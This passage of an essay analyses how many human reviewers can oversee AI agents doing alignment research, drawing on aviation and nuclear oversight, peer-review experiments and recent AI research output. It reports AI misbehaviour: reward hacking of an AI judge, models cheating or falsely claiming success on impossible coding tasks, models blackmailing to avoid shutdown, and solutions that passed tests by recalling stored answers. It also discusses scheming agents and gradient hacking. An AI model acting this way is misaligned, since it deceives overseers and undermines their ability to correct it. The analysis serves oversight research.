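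Doubts about the oversight of these delegates predate the 737 MAX disasters. DOT OIG (2015), a report by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, followed a request from Representative Peter DeFazio, who was concerned that the FAA might lack the resources and risk-based tools to oversee the delegates. A later timeline, DOT OIG (2020), shows that Boeing, the FAA and the inspector general were identifying problems while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX 8. These problems were not specific to that aircraft but may have affected its certification.

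Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after automated flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general published *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* in February 2021. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, the inspector general found that the FAA office responsible for Boeing had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers. They dealt with a Boeing organisation of 1,500 employees who did most of the certification work for the FAA.

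That is 60 delegates for each engineer or project manager. If each of the 25 had divided a 40-hour week equally among the delegates, every delegate would have received 40 minutes of attention.

The FAA was short of information as well as people. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA's guidance on adding new technology to existing aircraft was inadequate and the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) adds that FAA officials had not received details of design changes, and that the agency lacked the expertise and staff to oversee Boeing's delegates properly. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help much if nobody tells them what has changed, although FAA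 staff with more time might have asked for those details.

The inspector general also criticised how the FAA protected and used the people it had. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the programme did not prevent delegates from having conflicting duties, and that interference with their work remained a concern. The FAA had not done enough to direct its oversight to the areas of highest risk. It was also slow to complete a report written after the first crash, which was still in management review when the second crash killed 157 people. Managers never finalised the report because they considered it "overtaken by events", according to The Columbian.

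Congress passed a law in December 2020 to strengthen staffing in the FAA division that oversees Boeing. Nearly four years later, DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) still found the agency's processes ineffective. AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) notes that the FAA was not using data to target its audits and had not structured them to give a comprehensive picture. Because this audit concerned aircraft manufacturing rather than certification, the subject of the 2021 findings, it doesn't test the new staffing. It does suggest that an institution can have staff and procedures and still check the wrong things.

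Experts whom a laboratory employs to judge its own agents have much the same conflict of interest as Boeing's delegates, because the company whose work they check also pays their salaries. The comparison is imperfect in other respects, since Boeing's delegates were trained engineers with legal responsibilities, and the FAA could not read a transcript of everything they did.

### A committee of fifteen

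Nuclear power offers a more encouraging precedent for oversight by a small group. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which now advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has at most 15 members. In 1956, the committee told the commission's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, that there was too little information to be confident that a proposed reactor near Detroit would be safe. The Atomic Energy Commission allowed construction anyway. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring it to report publicly on applications to build reactors.

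The Detroit reactor, Fermi 1, suffered a partial meltdown in 1966. One well-founded warning is weak evidence of how reliably the committee detected problems, and its reviews did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But the episode shows that a few experts can recognise inadequate evidence for a safety claim, even when the organisation they advise wants to proceed.

The committee's task was much narrower than that of the FAA's Boeing office. The committee considered a limited number of large decisions, and the regulator's own full-time staff examined each application in detail. Its members did not work for the company seeking a licence, and after 1957 the regulator could not keep their objections private. In alignment research, the closest equivalent is a small group of experts who make the final safety judgement after a much larger staff has checked the results. The precedent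 gives little reason to think that 15 people could also do the checking.

### What it costs to grow

People who favour a small group can accept much of this and still object to expanding it. If strong judges are rare, each new reviewer is likely to be weaker than the last, and a larger group is harder to coordinate. Six people form 15 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while 60 people form 1,770. Dividing people into teams can avoid most of those conversations, but information can then get lost between teams, as it did between Boeing and the FAA.

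Hiring more people also takes up the experts' time. If six experts hire 54 people, and training each of them takes a tenth of an expert's working week, the training would take up the time of 5.4 experts and leave almost nobody to review research. If the critical period lasts 6 to 12 months, it might end just as the institution finishes training its staff.

The objection that new staff would be weaker judges is easier to answer, because they need not vote on the final verdict. They could repeat experiments, read random samples of transcripts and check that someone follows up each warning, while the most experienced people keep the decisions that need their judgement. The time experts would spend on training is a stronger argument against growing late. Hiring the same 54 people a year or two before the critical period would take as many hours of the experts' time, but the agents would be producing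 less for them to review.

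## The case that more human reviewers would not solve the problem

Hiring early would provide more hours of review, but those hours only help if reviewers can recognise serious errors. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can do this reliably. In their May 2026 paper, they argue that alignment research by AI agents could convince everyone who checks it and still be badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

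They worry that people will fail to align the next system but believe they have succeeded. They set aside sabotage by a scheming agent. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the system, because people would at least know that they had failed.

In one plan for automating alignment research, people and the current agents assess the next agent, which then helps assess its successor. The assessors therefore have to estimate both whether the next agent is scheming and whether people will be able to judge its research. A mistake in one assessment could undermine every later assessment.

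### How an error could survive review

The argument starts from the premise that developers can measure a model's coding ability more directly than its safety. To improve a coding model, a team can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. A team assessing the safety of a very capable system has no such direct test, so it has to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of the model's internal workings, and experiments on weaker models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

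Someone then has to judge how much a proxy reveals about the system itself, and Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically flawed on questions like this. One of their examples is the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Physicists abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The belief was reasonable at the time because other known waves needed something to travel through. Consulting more physicists in 1880 would not have helped, since they would have reasoned the same way. A single example can't show how common such errors are.

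Training could make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 serious errors, and reviewers can recognise 80 of them. Developers reward the agent for reports that reviewers approve, and it learns to avoid 76 of those 80. The reports now contain 24 errors, of which reviewers can recognise only four, so their detection rate has fallen from 80% to 17%. The work has improved and looks almost free of errors, but reviewers still miss the same 20. If every reviewer recognises the same kinds of error, adding more reviewers will not help to find them.

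Training can also make the work worse. The baseline experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a language model on mathematics problems, with the approval of another model, the judge, as the reward. The judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. Human experts may be harder to fool than this judge, so the experiment shows only that approval can rise while correctness falls.

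Models already fake success when they can't achieve it. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily, so these figures don't measure how many errors go undetected.

Physicists eventually gave up the aether because experiments exposed the mistake. Alignment researchers may not have time to find their mistakes this way, because a company could release a dangerous system based on a wrong assessment. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A developer can train an AI to trade with pretend money, then with real money, and recover from the losses, but nobody can release a misaligned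 superintelligence and retrain it after the catastrophe.

How serious this problem is depends partly on how abruptly AI systems improve, which Griffin lists as one of the underlying disagreements. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, failures in deployed systems can reveal mistaken assumptions before the stakes get much higher. Leike gives evidence of this kind in *Alignment is not solved*. After early models proved willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, his colleagues added some training data aimed at such behaviour, and its rate in their tests has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. But he describes this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do.

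### Why AI errors may be harder to find than human ones

People make undetected errors too, so Bowkis and colleagues need to explain why automation would make matters worse. They give five reasons, one of which is training for approval. Another is that agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could recognise a test from details that a reviewer would never think to check. Experience should help, since reviewers can add file names to a checklist once they know that file names can reveal a test.

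The third reason is that agents running on the same model share its weights, training data and any biases in its training, so they may repeat one mistake across many papers. Pfau, one of the paper's four authors, made a similar point in a comment on Leike's post. He argued that human science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. He added that reviewers can't check an agent's small judgements separately, because agents make them throughout a project. Many of these judgements probably matter little, and reviewers can change the agents' instructions in response to a recurring mistake, but only if they notice it.

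Agents can also produce far more research than people can, which pressures reviewers to read quickly and allows more hidden connections between results. Extra reviewers would relieve the time pressure, but they might not find the connections. The problem gets worse if agents start to design their own measures of success, because a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that optimises for it.

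Finally, a method for aligning superintelligence might depend on arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or rules of thumb learned from vast amounts of data. This is the most speculative reason, since nobody has found such a method. If a method does depend on such arguments, adding reviewers won't help unless at least one of them can follow the argument.

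### Ten reassuring papers with one shared assumption

People can also go wrong by combining results that are individually sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by the current agent, each providing evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. The papers share a weakness that the people combining them don't know about. Perhaps all ten assume the persona selection model, a theory that explains an AI assistant's behaviour by the character that the underlying model has learned to play.

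Some invented probabilities show how much this could matter. Suppose people start with a 20% chance that the next agent is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming, so each one halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds after all ten are

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx \frac{1}{4100}$$

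which is a probability of about 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming agent would produce the ten reassuring results just as readily as a safe one. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \left[0.9 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} + 0.1\right] \approx \frac{1}{40}$$

The probability of scheming is now about 2.5%, roughly 100 times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it, because the chance that the theory is wrong would still be 10%. A single study that cut that chance to 1% would bring the probability of scheming down to about 0.3%.

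A reviewer could check all ten papers carefully, find no mistakes, and still end up far too confident. Ten reviewers who each read one paper might do even worse, because none of them would notice that the papers share an assumption. A reviewer who doubted the theory would be more useful than the one reviewer or the ten. So the argument is much stronger against adding similar reviewers than against adding people who think differently.

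Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as a shared technique. Others are much harder to find, and a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. The connections can also change suddenly. If the next agent learned to manipulate its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time. Safety engineers have proposed mapping the connections as a network of probabilities, but the map can only include connections that somebody has thought of.

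Basing the assessment on a few key papers would simplify the connections, which is partly why selective reading appeals to a small group. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

One reader of the paper replied that people would know some AI-generated research was bad and would give all of it less weight. The main harm would then be lost productivity, because millions of AI papers would change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones. But suppose that people in the worked example treat each result as only 1.2 times as likely to come from a safe agent as from a scheming one. After ten papers, they would put the chance of scheming at about 4%, which is slightly too cautious. After 100 papers, they would put it below one in 300 million. So when agents can write hundreds of papers, people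 need to limit how far the whole collection can change their minds, as well as discount each paper.

### Three remedies and what they lack

Bowkis and colleagues expect that better selection and training of human judges, clearer interfaces and structured adversarial review would help, but probably not enough. They think developers need agents that do hard-to-supervise tasks well in the first place, and that agents can't learn this from human approval.

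Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the ability generalises to harder ones. For example, an agent trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests might also become good at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may only learn to predict their results. Developers also can't check whether the ability has transferred unless they can judge the harder task. They would need either a theory that reliably predicts how training generalises or a better way to evaluate the agent's work.

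Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided, might provide that evaluation. Many versions break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person may only have to settle one crucial point. However, some of the smaller questions still need difficult judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the next agent. Existing methods also have no good way to combine answers that are probabilities with hidden connections between them. Recent experiments leave this problem open. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* covers coding, puzzles and formal proofs, where researchers can check the answers. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* reports that proposals became more accurate, but that debaters also learned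 to exploit the judge.

A third idea is to condense the research, which Bowkis and colleagues call compactification. An agent would periodically write a few new papers meant to capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. More accurate predictions would give the new papers a higher score, and developers could train agents to raise that score. People would then have far less to read, and the safety assessment would depend on fewer connected results.

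But the score measures how faithfully the new papers represent the old ones, and the old ones may be wrong. If all ten papers in the example relied on a false theory, a perfectly faithful condensed version would rely on it too. The false theory might at least be easier to spot in three papers than in 3,000. Compactification is so far a proposal for further research, and Bowkis and colleagues report no results from it.

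Pfau and a co-author, Irving, are now involved in Resolution, a new nonprofit whose approach relies partly on theory. Its founders believe a more principled approach gives people better ways to filter automated research. According to Reed's summary of an interview with Irving, AI models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs, and a proof that some alignment method faces a fundamental obstacle could justify slowing down. Using theory in this way would turn some fuzzy work into crisp work, but people would still have to judge whether a proof's assumptions hold for a real system.

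### Whether research by people alone would be safer

Much of the argument also applies to research done without AI. People can't directly measure the safety of a future system either, and a company could act on their mistakes just as early. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors, and say that alignment research at any given moment could be mostly correct or mostly incorrect without anyone being able to tell. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Christopher Summerfield of Oxford and the AI Security Institute argued that circular methods may be making current research on scheming misleading, and compared it to research on ape language in the 1970s. A commenter on Griffin's note observed that alignment without a measurable goal is hard for people too.

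The argument is therefore a weak reason to prefer human research on principle. Its case against automation depends on the five reasons why AI errors may be harder to find, and most of these are differences of degree. Human researchers also write to please reviewers and share intellectual fashions. Nobody has measured how much worse the problem is for AI. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them with AI assistance.

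Leike expects people to understand the work of an automated researcher of roughly human ability, because it is in their own field. If agents lack good research taste, he suggests letting them try many ideas, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition would catch lucky results, but it would not test the assumption shared by the ten papers in the example.

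He also acknowledges that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite devoting much of its 2025 scalable oversight research to them. He thinks this doesn't have to delay automation, partly because his team spends only a small fraction of its alignment research time on decisions based on taste. But that fraction is a poor guide to the risk, because the whole plan depends on the final safety judgement, which may take very little time.

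## How much research one expert can check

The final safety judgement may take little time, but the results behind it take much longer to check. How long depends on whether the reviewer is checking for correctness, importance or relevance to safety. A result is correct if the experiment, proof or code supports the claim in the write-up, and a correct result is important if it tells researchers something worth knowing. Its relevance to safety is how far it should change estimates of how likely the next system is to be dangerous. A paper could correctly show that some new training makes a small model lie less, and interest many researchers, but reveal very little about a far more capable model.

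The best measurements of expert review concern correctness. They come from medicine and software, where researchers have had far more time to study reviewers than in alignment research.

### Papers with planted errors

Journal referees spend a median of about five hours on a paper, according to *Global State of Peer Review* (2018), a report by the peer-review tracking company Publons. That is enough time to read a manuscript and write a review, but rarely enough to rerun the analysis.

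Medical journals have planted errors in manuscripts to test how much reviewers notice. Baxt and colleagues (*Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, 1998) wrote a report of an invented migraine treatment trial and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to all 262 reviewers of an emergency medicine journal, and 203 returned reviews. Reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who wanted revisions found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. About two-thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

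The *British Medical Journal* got similar results with its own reviewers. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who responded mentioned two of the eight on average. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training some of them after the first paper made little difference.

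Together these experiments suggest that reviewers detect between a quarter and a third of planted errors. This may understate what reviewers can do, because these were volunteers with no data or code to examine. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw also has little reason to list the other eight. A paid expert with full access to an agent's files might do much better. But the planted errors were standard mistakes in clinical trials, such as biased randomisation, and these reviewers should have known to look for them. An agent's mistakes may be less familiar and therefore harder to detect.

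Much of what a research agent produces is code, and people can miss defects when they read it too quickly. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed records from a training course in which engineers logged every defect in their own programs. Engineers who reviewed their code at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects. At 200 lines an hour, a 10,000-line project would take one person 50 hours. In *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, Cohen (2006), whose company sells code review software, describes 2,500 reviews at Cisco. In 87% of the reviews done faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average, though some of that code may have been easier to read and contained fewer defects.

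### Forty-five papers from one machine

Research agents can fill a reviewer's schedule with very little human input. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports an experiment in which large groups of agents worked for several weeks without being given any scientific ideas. The researchers described a topic or a whole field, supplied papers and software, and told the agents to make real progress and not to stop. The agents chose the problems. The scope ranged from one family of quantum algorithms for optimisation to a whole field, such as mixed-integer nonlinear programming, which covers optimisation problems that combine whole-number choices with curved constraints.

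An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and agents running on one company's model checked work produced by another company's model. The researchers later asked for papers and formal proofs and chose which of the agents' suggested topics to write up, but they did not correct any of the science. Most runs used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on a single machine, through four ordinary subscriptions that cost $800 a month in total. At the two providers' pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

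In its first day, one run produced more notes than the researchers could read in a week. The whole output consists of 45 potential papers in five theoretical areas and eight proposed programmes of laboratory work on catalysts. Twenty-two of the papers are complete drafts, nine share one long summary document, and 14 exist only as notes. Most of the claimed advances are ordinary, such as a sharper bound on a known quantity, but a few of the drafts would settle published conjectures if correct.

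Gusev and Bernal Neira have checked some of this material and found no major scientific error. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the rest. If a reader who never misses a serious error checked ten papers picked at random and found none, about a quarter of all the papers could still contain one. The pair expect the drafts to do about as well as a batch of human submissions, which means that some would fail review.

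Agents found every error the two researchers know of before either researcher had looked at the work. One project produced guaranteed lower bounds for standard optimisation problems, along with certificates that a separate program could check. The agents first claimed success on 269 of 289 problems. In a later audit, an agent found that the checking program had been accepting invalid steps. Once repaired, the program accepted only 188 of the old certificates, and a new run reached 203. Nobody showed that any of the bounds was false. No person reviewed the same material independently, so we can't tell from this episode whether a human expert would have found the fault.

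The researchers estimate the backlog by allowing three working days for each item:

$$(45 + 8) \times 3 = 159 \text{ working days}$$

Checking 53 items at three days each would take one person more than seven months of full-time work. The three days is an assumption, and they think it is more likely too short than too long. It covers checking correctness, novelty and usefulness, which is a broader review than a journal referee does in five hours. If the agents took four weeks to produce the 53 items, keeping up with that one machine would have taken about eight full-time reviewers.

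A laboratory could avoid much of this work by asking for fewer results. The agents had instructions to keep going indefinitely, and nobody needed all 45 papers. But agents also have to try many things before one succeeds, and someone has to decide which results to keep. Other projects have already resorted to reading only some of the output. ScientistTwo, another automated system, generated 86 papers, and human reviewers read 33 of them, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira.

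Checking doesn't always use up the time that AI saves. The same paper cites a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. For 46% of those whose work AI speeds up, checking its output uses more than a quarter of the time saved, and for the rest it uses a quarter or less. The survey can't show whether they check enough. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that when research took months, nobody could put their name to more work than they understood. Now a person can approve far more than they have read, and their signature doesn't show whether they read it.

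### Hundreds of checks on the wrong question

More hours of checking help little if the checks test the wrong thing. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap*, gave agents eight research problems in computer chip design. In one, the agents appeared to have built a general method for improving circuits on reprogrammable chips. It passed hundreds of tests, which correctly confirmed that the circuits ran and did what they should, but did not test whether the method was general. In fact, the program was recognising each input and returning a good solution it had stored earlier. Inputs outside the stored collection revealed this.

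Another of the eight problems shows that a correct result can be irrelevant. Designers often choose between versions of a circuit using a quick estimate of how the physical chip will behave. The agents found the version that scored best on that estimate, but the resulting physical design could be worse. Checking the optimisation more thoroughly would not have revealed this, because the optimisation was correct. The team discovered the problem by running the later stages of the design process, where they could measure the outcome they cared about. Alignment researchers usually can't measure that outcome for a future system.

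In both cases the useful check changed what the agents did next. The team also spent some attention stopping checks that weren't useful. In a project on circuit logic, four of the 16 human interventions that Zhu and colleagues selected for analysis cut back reviews and procedures that the agents had added for themselves. Eight trials by one group are a small sample, but they suggest that counting hours of review or tests passed can mislead people about how well anyone has examined a claim.

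### The release of 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics should be one of the easiest fields in which to check an agent's work, because experts nearly always agree eventually on whether a proof is correct. It also has the largest public backlog of work to check. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board, but they instead set up the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

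AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should release AI-generated mathematics, and more than 600 replied. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, restates the field's usual standard that authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves, and take full responsibility for it. Agents can now produce arguments that the person who prompted them can't understand or verify. The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use.

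A week later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the advisory group had not endorsed the findings. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. One person spending five hours on each manuscript would need about 90 working weeks for a first reading of all 722. Spending three days on each, as the Purdue researchers allowed, would take nearly ten years.

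OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company's internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

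The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because some of the revisions were minor and nobody had read everything closely in a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a formal proof that a computer can check. About 42% of the main results had one. At the end of November, Infobae was still reporting that figure and the same three withdrawals.

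Even a formal proof leaves some checking to people. OpenAI published one in September for its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the formal proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the formal proof does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

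Importance is harder to settle, and mathematicians have judged it very differently. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the October release the start of a new era. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague looked up the paper on one of his own favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and would have rejected it as a journal editor. A reviewer who can't follow a paper can hardly judge what it contributes, even when a computer has confirmed the proof.

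OpenAI used outside experts differently when it announced three more results on 26 October. One was a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Three complexity theorists, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to check it, according to Inc. Russia. Another was a 1,147-page proof about the theory that underlies particle physics. Five physicists are assessing it, and the committee wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. These two results have occupied eight leading experts. Few of the earlier results need that much attention, but giving each of the 372 groups a panel of four would require nearly 1,500 reviewers, or asking the same people repeatedly.

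### What twenty reviewers would catch

An illustrative example shows how reading time and detection rates combine. Suppose agents produce 500 results a week and a careful check takes five hours. Twenty reviewers who each have 20 hours a week for checking have 400 hours between them, so they can read 80 results, or 16%. If they choose the results at random and each reviewer finds 40% of the serious flaws in what they read, the share of all serious flaws they catch is

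$$0.16 \times 0.40 = 0.064$$

or 6.4%. The 40% is somewhat better than referees managed in the planted-error experiments.

Triage, which means choosing which results a person will examine closely, makes a large difference. If it puts 80% of the flawed results among the 80 that people read, they catch

$$0.80 \times 0.40 = 0.32$$

or 32% of the flaws. Other detection rates change both figures in proportion:

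| Share of flaws a reviewer finds in a result | Caught with random selection | Caught with triage |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.8% | 24% |
| 40% | 6.4% | 32% |
| 60% | 9.6% | 48% |

With random selection, doubling the number of reviewers would raise the share of flaws caught only from 6.4% to 12.8%. With good triage, the extra 20 people would do more by giving the same 80 results a second reading. If the two readers' mistakes were independent, which they may well not be, they would find 64% of the flaws in each result, and the panel would catch 51% of all flaws.

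Reading faster could also help. At two and a half hours per result, the original 20 reviewers could check 160 results, and they would catch more flaws in total as long as their detection rate stayed above 20%. That might be reasonable for a batch of candidate training methods, but not for a result that the safety assessment depends on.

Checking randomly selected results catches few flaws, but it lets reviewers estimate how many there are. Suppose the reviewers find serious flaws in four of the 80 results. If they detect 40% of flawed results, the 80 probably contained ten, which implies about 62 among the week's 500. If they assumed they had found every flaw, they would estimate only 25. Chance makes one week's estimate very rough, with a plausible range from under 20 to more than 150, but combining several weeks' results would narrow it. Results chosen by triage can't be used for this estimate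 because triage deliberately picks suspicious ones, so the reviewers have to spend some of their 400 hours on results that look fine. They would also have to know their detection rate, which the medical journals could measure only by planting errors themselves.

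## How far AI tools extend a reviewer's reach

AI tools could raise that detection rate, or let the same twenty reviewers check more than 80 results a week. The tools differ in what they leave for people to do. Some criticise a paper or rerun its code. Proof assistants check formal mathematics, and methods such as debate try to turn a hard judgement into easier ones.

### What AI reviewers find and miss

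Researchers usually test an AI reviewer by comparing its verdicts with a conference's decisions, but those decisions are an unreliable standard. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares individual criticisms rather than verdicts.

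The study covered 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, whose original drafts and human reviews were public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each read the draft, the supplementary files and any code, and wrote up to five criticisms. Forty-five scientists from matching subfields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms by people and models. They judged whether each criticism was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and well supported. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

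| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer but fewer trivial ones. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant. The models were limited to five criticisms, while the human reviewers had no limit and made 8.8 on average. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for the models, but it may also have helped them by encouraging them to leave out minor points.

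No human reviewer had raised about 26% of the AI criticisms. Of these, 82% were correct, and 48% were also significant and well supported. But the three models together raised only 59% of the human criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported, so a laboratory that replaced its human reviewers with these models would have missed the other 41%. The models usually looked at the same parts of the paper as people did, but often found a different fault there.

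The models also repeated one another, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would. When every criticism by one AI reviewer is paired with every criticism by another, 21.0% of the pairs make the same point about the same part of the paper. For two human reviewers, the figure is 3.1%. Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews, because longer reviews lower the percentage. Two reviewers who share two criticisms overlap in 2 of 16 pairs (12.5%) if they make four criticisms each, but in only 2 of 81 (2.5%) if they make nine each. Even allowing for this, the averages imply that two AI reviewers shared more than half of their points, compared with about a quarter for two people.

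The scientists' comments help explain why some criticisms were false or unhelpful. The scientists complained most often that a model had applied a general standard without accounting for the field's norms. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for omitting the details needed to repeat its analysis, but a specialist pointed out that CERN normally keeps these details internal. In 37 comments, the scientists noted that a model had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted an air-quality study for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave the equation.

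The models did better at tedious work, such as checking statistical assumptions and reading code. GPT-5.2 found an ambiguity by comparing one paper's mathematics with its code, and the scientist who rated that criticism admitted to rarely reading code because it takes so long. Having a model check code is useful for alignment research, much of which is code. A person still has to decide which criticisms are fatal, and even the scientists agreed on a criticism's significance only 60% of the time.

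Relying on an AI reviewer's final verdict would be riskier. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built an automated reviewer for a system that writes machine learning papers. Its average accuracy on accepted and rejected papers from 2025 was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in one of the NeurIPS experiments. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for people, and matched their overall accuracy only because it wrongly rejected far fewer good papers. Cautious experts overseeing alignment research would rather reject good papers than accept bad ones. The 52% doesn't measure how often the tool accepts *unsound* papers, however, because conferences also reject sound papers that they find unexciting.

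### Rerunning the analysis

A reviewer with the data and code can also check a result by rerunning the analysis. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues tested how much AI helps with this in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026). They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science article with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors, and suggest further tests of the conclusions.

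Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT freely. People in the AI-led teams could not read the article, data or code themselves and had to do everything through ChatGPT.

| Type of team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

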